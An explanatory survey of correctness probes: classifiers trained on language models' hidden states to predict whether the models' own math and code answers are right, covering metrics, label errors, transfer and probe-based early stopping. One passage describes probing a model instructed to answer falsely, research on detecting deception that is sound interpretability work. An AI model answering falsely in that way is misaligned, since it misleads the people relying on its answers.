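# Internal probes that predict whether a language model's own solution is correct

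## What hidden states, probes and correctness labels are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. When it solves a mathematics problem or writes a program, a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. To look for signs of the difference inside the network, researchers record the numbers the model computes while it works. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the model's answer is correct. A probe trained for this purpose is called a correctness probe.

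The question matters most for truth elicitation, which means finding out what a model represents as true, including on questions people cannot check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to write text people rate highly may produce errors that its raters cannot detect. If the numbers inside the model separate right answers from wrong ones even in these cases, a probe could catch some of the errors raters miss.

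### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model used in many probing studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, and researchers have to choose which of them to probe.

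Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token of the text. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole text. There is less agreement about which layer to use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes at early to middle layers could distinguish true from false statements about a city's location, but only probes at much later layers could distinguish true from false sums.

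A model writes its answer one token at a time and takes each new token back in as input. Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Asked for 14 × 14, a model might write that 10 × 14 is 140 and 4 × 14 is 56, and then answer 196. All of these tokens have hidden states too, so a probe can read a hidden state before the model has written anything, partway through the reasoning, or at the answer.

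The meaning of a good score depends on when the probe is applied. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) examined 1,557 answers to logic questions and found that 56% stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning, before the line marked as the final answer. A probe applied just before that line may only be checking an answer the model has already given, rather than predicting whether the model will answer correctly.

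### Linear probes and neural-network probes

Most correctness probes are linear. A linear probe computes the probability that an answer is correct as

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b moves this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the total z into a number between 0 and 1: a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Take a toy hidden state of only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a probe with w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.5. The total is 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and p is 0.73. The vector w also marks out a direction in the space of hidden states. States that lie further along it get higher probabilities, which is why papers speak of a "correctness direction" or a "truth direction".

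To fit the probe, researchers collect hidden states from many answers and label each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln p for each correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for each incorrect one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.9 if the probe gives it 0.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. This procedure is called logistic regression. The language model stays frozen while the probe is fitted. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed such probes for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared them to thermometers, which take a measurement without changing the thing they measure.

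With 4,096 weights and perhaps 500 answers, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore add a second penalty on large weights and test the probe only on questions not used to fit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does both. It divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe fitted on the other four. All hidden states from one question have to stay in the same group, because hidden states from one chain of thought closely resemble each other. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because rows built from one source item were in both the training and the test data.

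A neural-network probe puts extra layers between the hidden state and the final probability. The probe in Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, has three, with 256, 128 and 64 units. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Such a probe can detect combinations that no weighted sum captures, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present. But it can also do much of the computation itself, in which case its success reveals little about the hidden state.

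*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check for memorisation, due to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which the same probe is trained on random labels that it can learn only by memorising. The gap in accuracy between real and random labels tends to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar test on their probe, which reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data with the true labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones. It therefore had some capacity to memorise, but far too little to explain the 86.4%. Linear probes, however, miss information that a hidden state encodes non-linearly, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent.

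### AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe scores three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible correct-incorrect pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A probe that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

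Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. If only 17% of cases are positive, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is right 83% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every case the same score.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores above by ten leaves it at 0.89, even though the probe then gives every answer less than a one-in-ten chance of being correct. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which AUROC does not measure. If a probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8, it is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are correct and overconfident if only 55 are.

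Azaria and Mitchell applied their probe to sentences that the language model had written itself. The probe gave most of these sentences high scores, and with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it classified 64% of them correctly. When they chose the cut-off on a separate part of the data, it rose to about 0.88 and accuracy rose to 71%, so the probe's ranking of the sentences was more informative than its raw probabilities suggested.

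### Where correctness labels come from

A correctness probe needs many labelled answers, and a program can label answers to mathematics and programming problems. For mathematics, it extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with a reference. For code, it runs the model's code on a set of tests and labels the code correct if every test passes. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which is about using the same labels as rewards in training, describes the label as the output of a fixed rule applied to the question, the response and the reference.

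Labeling a solution as correct or incorrect doesn't require the ability to solve the problem. Someone who never learned to multiply can see that 197 doesn't match a reference answer of 196. But a person must first have supplied that answer or written the tests, and nobody can do this for a question that no one can answer. A few tasks don't need a person to do either. Kirin's logic questions come from a generator, and a truth-table checker computes the right answer to each.

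The labels are easy to produce, but they contain errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) stresses that an answer checker only extracts a string, tidies it and compares it with another string. It may well reject a correct "one half" where the reference has "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such failures, cites a rule-based checker that produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. References can also be wrong, and the same survey reports that this is true of 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. Both methods can also accept flawed solutions, since a program can pass the available tests but fail on other inputs, and faulty reasoning can produce a correct number.

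Random label errors mostly add noise to what a probe learns, but systematic errors are worse because the probe can learn to predict something other than correctness. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Kirin at first allowed the model 224 tokens per answer, and 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the checker could read were correct. Many of the answers first labeled "incorrect" had hit the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned in part to predict long answers.

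### A statement the model reads and an answer it produces

A statement-truth probe is easy to confuse with a probe that predicts whether a model's own solution is correct, because both classify something as right or wrong. A statement-truth probe works on sentences that the model reads but doesn't generate. Researchers write "14 × 14 = 196" and "14 × 14 = 197", run the model on each, and train the probe to tell true sentences from false ones. The label depends only on the sentence, so it is the same for every model.

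For a correctness probe, each label records whether one model's answer to a question is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is 14 × 14?", writes some reasoning and arrives at 197. This answer is labelled "incorrect". Another model, or the same model on a second try, may answer 196 and get the label "correct" for the same question.

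The errors also differ in origin, since someone deliberately put the error in the false sentence, while the model's own computation led to the mistake in the wrong answer. When the model in Lu's example was asked afterwards whether its answer was correct, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.86. A correctness probe can also be applied before any answer exists, when there is no statement whose truth it could be tracking.

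*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains probes for both targets on the same hidden state. A model reads a programming problem and a candidate program, then judges whether the program works. From the hidden state at the last token before the verdict, one probe predicts whether the program is correct, and another predicts whether the model's verdict is correct. If the model rejects a broken program, the first label is 0 and the second is 1. Researchers disagree about whether statement-truth probes and correctness probes nevertheless detect a single underlying feature.

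### Early history

Both lines of work developed within about a year. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (July 2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues asked models for the probability that their own answers were true. They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether the models would answer it correctly. This second method was close to a correctness probe, but it was not strictly a probe because training changed the whole model as well as the added classifier. In December 2022, Burns and colleagues fitted a linear statement-truth probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It averaged 71.2% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used labelled statements on six topics, testing each topic with a probe trained on the other five. Average accuracy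 was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe scores well on new questions, the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness, but the score doesn't show what that information is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for a probe that reads a single hidden state before the model has written any code. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting length, so the researchers subtracted from the hidden states whatever length predicts linearly. Even after this correction, the probe may be detecting the difficulty of the task, or whether the model would endorse its own answer, since models tend to endorse their correct answers and reject their incorrect ones.

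A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use, which Belinkov counts among the main limitations of probing. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its training doesn't test whether the model's output depends on the information it finds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from a list of candidates. A linear probe on the final layer's hidden states still recovered the right value with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times the chance rate.

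To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation and see how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a statement-truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer falsely. They split the hidden states into thousands of separate features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" output responded to it. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the output on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model therefore used some of the information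 the probe read, but researchers could not tell which part from the probe's weights alone.

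## Correctness of answers in mathematical reasoning

A long solution can contain many answers to the same question. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted the open model Qwen3-32B at seven points while it worked on a word problem about two people's ages, and made it answer each time. It gave 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, and the correct answer is 109. The probes in this section predict whether one such answer is correct, whether it comes partway through the reasoning or at the end. The 112 therefore counts as incorrect even though the model later got the question right. Most of the probes read a hidden state at the answer or just before it, and a few are used to predict much earlier whether the final answer will be correct.

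### Three-digit addition

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B IT, a small Google model, simple sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token was the hundreds digit, the only digit the probes had to predict. The model got 3,329 of about 320,000 sums wrong, and all but one of these errors had a wrong hundreds digit, so ignoring the other digits made almost no difference.

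The researchers then put together 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong. They trained some probes to predict the digit the model was about to write and others to predict the correct digit.

In the model's later layers, the hidden states for different digits lie roughly on a circle. One of the probes makes use of this. It has two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and computes

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

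The circular probe treats two weighted sums as the coordinates of a point and uses atan2 to find the point's angle, which gives the digit, so half a turn means 5. This probe predicted the model's own digit about 92% of the time in the last four or five of Gemma's 26 layers. A neural-network probe and a logistic regression with a separate weight vector for each digit did equally well. A probe that rounded a single weighted sum to the nearest digit failed at every layer, perhaps because digits on a circle do not lie in order along any line.

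The same three kinds of probe recovered the digit of the true sum with more than 90% accuracy. A probe that only detected Gemma's upcoming output would have scored about 50%, because half of those outputs were wrong. Even if these probes made all their mistakes on sums that Gemma got wrong, they would still have been right on about 80% of those sums.

A probe might also get this result by adding the two numbers itself, since the hidden state carries them too. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan checked this at layer 5, where neural-network probes could already recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add, they should have found the true sum there too, but they found it only in much deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes can denoise but the model fails to turn into the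 right digit. The check doesn't fully rule out addition by the probes, since deeper layers may also hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. But the circular probe has only two weight vectors, so it has little capacity for arithmetic.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar result without a probe. The experiment copied hidden states from single tokens in a model's reasoning on GSM8K problems into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B often answered correctly this way, including in cases where the original reasoning had reached a wrong answer. Because the second run also included the question, the inserted state may not have contained the whole answer.

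Comparing the model's digit with the true one is enough to detect errors. Three of the five detectors in the addition study use a pair of separately trained probes and report an error when the probes' digits disagree. The fourth uses two circular probes trained together and passes the difference between their angles through a sigmoid. The fifth is a neural network trained to classify answers directly as correct or incorrect. Most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers, and the best reached nearly 96%.

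These figures come from data in which half the answers are wrong, whereas Gemma normally gets about 1% of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on right and wrong answers alike. In 10,000 ordinary sums it would catch 99 of the 104 errors, but it would also flag 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would actually be wrong.

The detectors also worked on sums inside word problems. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan took GSM8K problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and prompted Gemma to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums classified about 85% of these steps correctly, nearly matching detectors trained on the word problems. When Gemma wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector's accuracy was 72%, against a baseline of 50%. Results for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, were similar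 to Gemma's on bare sums and on word problems with steps written as equations.

Finding errors was much easier than fixing them. The best detector flagged 200 steps in Gemma's solutions to the word problems, and 178 of them were real errors. The researchers then told Gemma that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to try again. With the most successful wording, it corrected 11.8% of the errors, or about 21.

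### Answers inside long reasoning

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought, in which they may reach an answer, check it and try another method. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the answers that appear within these chains. They used six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five, whose names begin with "R1-Distill", were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning.

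To build their dataset, Zhang and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, looked for an answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one, so every chunk had one answer and one label. On 491 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced 3,380 chunks, or about seven answers per problem. A language model is less likely than a string-matching checker to mislabel an answer because of its formatting, but Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for Gemini's labels.

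The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk, usually after the answer has appeared in the text.

Most of the answers in the mathematics data are correct, at least outside the hardest problems. To stop the probe from simply learning to say "correct", Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the correct answers in the cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ w·α·yᵢ·ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)·ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

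Here yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, pᵢ is the probe's probability, and w is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of correct ones. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the training answers are correct and w is 0.30. If α is 1, correct and incorrect answers have the same total weight. The researchers tuned α along with the learning rate and the size of the probe, which could be linear or have one extra layer of 16 or 32 units.

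For each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers ranked the trained probes by accuracy on validation data and chose the smallest of the top ten. The chosen probe was linear in 14 cases. Because this rule favours small probes, the linear probes weren't necessarily the most accurate. Their place in the top ten still suggests that a weighted sum of the model's activations captures much of the information about whether an answer is correct.

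On new problems from the same dataset, AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and it was higher for mathematics than for logic puzzles. Probes on the larger models scored highest. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed 0.9 on AIME, a difficult American school competition, though this test had only 104 answers to 25 problems. The probes were also fairly well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 or lower in 21 of the 24 cases. ECE is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar predictions, between the predicted probability of being correct and the actual share of correct answers.

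Some of the accuracy figures overstate how well the probes distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K was 83% accurate, but it classified almost every answer as correct. Its macro F1, which weights both classes equally, was only 0.49.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that uses only the text, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Both methods predicted whether the final answers of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were correct on hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The text classifier, which used eleven features such as how often the model backtracks and how long its sentences are, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided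 beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that for both models.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states from earlier in the chunk, before the answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway through and 74% just before the end, compared with a peak of 79%. Most of these answers are correct anyway, so the rise in accuracy is more informative than its level. Much of the rise comes in the last tenth of the chunk, where the model is completing its answer.

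### Whether reasoning training creates the signal

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the correctness signal. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. On MATH, the chat model's probe had clearly lower classification scores and worse calibration, even when the researchers tested the reasoning model's probe on final answers only.

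However, the chat model supplied only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259. Other experiments have found strong signals in ordinary models. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes on complete solutions to 100 competition problems and tested some of them on 200 others. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.852, while the one for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 0.737, which fits the suggestion. But the highest score, 0.956, was for Qwen2.5-3B, which is smaller and is not a reasoning model. Reasoning training may well strengthen the signal in some models, but a model can have a strong signal without it.

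### Transfer between datasets

A probe that recognised correct answers in general would score just as well on new kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying each probe unchanged to the other datasets, including KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the ECE in brackets.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
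|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with almost no change in performance. A probe trained on GSM8K drops to 0.69 on AIME and to 0.56 on the logic puzzles, only slightly above chance. The loss from transfer to the puzzles is smaller than the 0.56 suggests, because even a probe trained on them reaches only 0.67.

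The probe trained on logic puzzles (bottom row) unexpectedly does better on all three mathematics datasets than on logic. On AIME, it beats the other mathematics probes and matches the 0.80 of the probe trained on AIME. This should not happen if mathematics and logic had entirely separate signals. The AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, but GSM8K has over 1,300. The logic data seems harder to classify, but a probe can apparently still learn something from it that applies to mathematics.

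Calibration is more fragile than ranking. On AIME, the transferred probes have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 to 0.31. A likely cause is the model's lower accuracy on AIME. In the training data, 71% of its GSM8K answers were correct but only 35% of its AIME answers were. A probe trained on mostly correct answers will give probabilities that are too high on harder problems, even when it ranks the answers reasonably well. Anyone using the probabilities would have to recalibrate them with labelled answers for each new kind of problem.

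### Stopping when the probe is confident

Reasoning models often keep working after they have reached the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues used their probe to decide when to stop. They ended R1-Distill-Llama-8B's solutions to MATH problems at the first answer whose predicted probability of being correct was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the complete reasoning, and the model used about 24% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. Stopping every solution after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

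Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that someone with access to the hidden states could save tokens, but it is weaker evidence about how the model uses the information. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, and it may keep checking its answers because those solutions contain repeated checks. It could use the signal to choose between rechecking an answer and starting afresh, and still write more than it needs. They do not report whether the model is more likely to stop after answers with high probe scores, which would be a first hint that it uses the signal.

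A stopping rule can also work well without detecting correctness, because stopping early loses nothing if the model is stuck on a wrong answer. For this reason, Dong and colleagues trained their own stopping rule to predict whether stopping would make the model miss a question that full reasoning gets right. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model has settled on its final answer, right or wrong. Stopping at that point kept 98% of the accuracy of full reasoning and saved 26% of the tokens, about as much as the correctness probe saved. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), probes for whether the answer will still change saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The probe of Zhang and colleagues may also work partly because it detects that the answer has settled.

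Setting the same token limit for every question can save many tokens without reading the model's output or internal states. Dong and colleagues compared such a limit with their learned rule, which uses the answers a model gives when interrupted. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the fixed limit 20.5%, but the difference varied widely. With at most 5% of questions lost, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the limit on mathematics with Qwen3 models, but 14 points less on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B.

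Stopping a model early also has practical complications, which the MATH experiment avoided because it took answers from solutions the model had already finished. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a model forced to stop sometimes keeps reasoning in the space meant for its final answer, and that some correct early answers came with reasoning too incomplete to support them. But they also found that longer reasoning sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and did so more often than randomness in the model's sampling would explain, so stopping early can also help.

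Only an intervention can show whether a model uses its correctness signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) presents causal evidence that models use internal confidence to decide whether to decline a question. It leaves open whether reasoning models use it to trigger checks during long reasoning. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reports that models often kept reasoning after they were highly confident in their current answer, when more reasoning brought little improvement on average. Training a model to predict this confidence partway through made its reasoning substantially shorter, although nothing in the training rewarded short solutions. So information about the current answer can affect when a model stops, at least after such training.

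Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probe to improve a model's answers. While the model generated its solution, they removed the part of the hidden state along the probe's error direction. Accuracy rose by at most four points, and at the strongest setting it fell by six points in the smaller of two models. They also replaced hidden states in wrong solutions with states from correct ones, and the smaller model's accuracy dropped from 65% to 35%. When they mixed the two in equal parts, it dropped to zero. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an intervention that severely disrupts the model's output can't show how the model normally uses the signal. Removing the error direction is more informative, but that experiment tested whether the direction can be used to improve answers. Even if it can't, a model could use the signal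 to decide when to check its work. Kirin also tried several ways of using probe directions to get better answers from a model, and none of them worked.

### How the signal develops during reasoning

Researchers disagree about how early in a solution a probe can predict whether the final answer will be correct. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained linear probes on hidden states from different points in the reasoning, mainly with Qwen3-8B, using 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After only four tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.84. A baseline that used text length and the model's uncertainty about its next token never exceeded 0.59.

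After four tokens the model has hardly written anything, so the probe's prediction is close to one made from the question alone. The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe can use difficulty to predict correctness. When the two groups were scored separately, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. David also shows that the probe's performance appears to decline later in the reasoning because the sample changes. Short solutions to easy problems drop out, which leaves mostly hard problems and few correct answers.

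Another problem with David's labels is that he stopped every solution after 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 were still unfinished. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 620 solutions were marked wrong, so running out of tokens may account for most of these. If so, the probe learned largely to predict which solutions would be long, as in Kirin's first GSM8K data.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. They told the model to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, recorded the hidden state just before each of these markers and before the final answer, and measured how far it moved from each point to the next. Between the first two steps, it moved about the same distance in correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8), but between the last step and the final answer, it moved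 farther in correct solutions (115.0) than in incorrect ones (101.6).

Probes predicted correctness better from late hidden states than from early ones. With hidden states from the first steps, the AUROC was about 0.63 on average across layers. With those from the last step and the final answer marker, the average was 0.83 and the best layer reached 0.87. For comparison, the number of steps alone gave 0.65, and measures of the model's uncertainty at the markers gave 0.77. The late probe still scored 0.85 when the researchers balanced the data by length. Part of the late signal may come from answers that the model has already stated in its last step.

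The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. David deliberately mixed easy and hard problems, which makes early prediction easier, while the grade-school problems in GSM8K vary less in difficulty. Results also vary by model. Yuan and colleagues found that their probe separated right from wrong solutions most strongly at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution. For the smaller model, their first-step AUROC was 0.787 on 89 problems, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84.

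The late signal in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* transferred poorly. The probe's score fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on competition problems, and to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model could write in any format. Only the form of the solution had changed in the second case, so the probe must have depended heavily on the prescribed steps. Acting on the signal helped little, as in the addition experiments. When the probe flagged a likely error, the researchers made the model write another step before answering. This corrected 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong but made 14 correct ones wrong, and overall accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

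Knowing where a solution goes wrong would be more useful. Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue several times from many points in a wrong solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the one after which almost no continuation succeeds. They trained a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model to find this step and compared it with a rule that uses only the solution's length and always guesses a step about the same fraction of the way through. In ten training runs, the probe never beat the rule. This may be partly because each label is based on only a few continuations.

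Their ordinary correctness probe was also more likely to miss errors that the model was less likely to undo by continuing. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions that had such a failing step, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions where the model could still have recovered at every point they tested.

### Which models researchers have tested

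All of these experiments use open models, because researchers need the weights to read hidden states. The addition results come from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and most of the step-by-step results come from models with 3 to 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are far better at mathematics, and their owners do not release the weights. These models would make few mistakes on GSM8K or three-digit sums, so a probe for one of them would need much harder problems. Many of those problems, such as proofs, cannot be graded just by comparing a final number with a reference.

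Existing results show no clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated to larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' data, probes tended to perform better on larger models. But Yuan and colleagues, using cross-validation on 100 problems, got an AUROC of 0.918 for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.669 at 7 billion, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion.

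## Correctness of generated code

One task in HumanEval asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compare two programs for it. One goes through the list two positions at a time but starts at position 1 instead of 0, a single-token error that makes it add numbers at odd positions. The other is the benchmark's own one-line solution. Code Llama 7B gives the incorrect program the higher probability.

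Correct programs for the same task can look entirely different, so researchers label code by running tests rather than comparing it with a reference solution. They label a program incorrect if it fails any test, so a program that fails on one unusual input gets the same label as one that never runs.

The best token position to probe is also less obvious for code than for mathematics. The last few tokens of a mathematics solution usually contain the answer whose correctness the probe has to predict. A code solution may end with a bracket or a sentence explaining the code, hundreds of tokens after the mistake.

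### Choosing a token and a layer

OPENIA, an early probe for code, was a neural network with two layers of 128 and 64 units. Its input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token the model wrote. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, tested it on five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval and MBPP, which require single functions, and in DevEval, which requires functions that fit into an existing software project.

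On new tasks from the benchmark it was trained on, the probe classified 73% to 79% of single functions correctly. Classifiers built on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two models that encode only the finished code, scored 64% to 75%. When the researchers trained the probe on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B it was 65%, which is worse than always answering "correct" would have been, because 79% of that model's HumanEval programs were correct. Bui and colleagues attribute part of the drop to differences in how the two benchmarks phrase prompts. In a preliminary test, training on a mixture of prompt formats raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which judged the programs by reading them, was right 93% to 97% of the time.

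The probe's accuracy was higher on DevEval, at 75% to 86%, but a rule that always answers "incorrect" would be about as accurate, because 75% to 88% of the programs in that dataset failed their tests. The probe's F1 scores, which reflect both false positives and false negatives, were somewhat higher than this rule would get, so the probe learned something about individual programs.

OPENIA's choice of hidden state was not always the best. For single functions, the best layer was 16 for Code Llama, 20 for DeepSeek Coder and 28 for Magicoder, all of which have 32 layers. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) found that the best token was the last one in the whole response for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, but the last one in the code for Code Llama.

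Their probe, AutoProbe, learns which hidden states to use. It takes the first and last tokens of the response and the first and last tokens of the code, at layers spaced evenly through the model. Each of these hidden states hᵢ gets a weight

αᵢ = exp(a·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·hⱼ)

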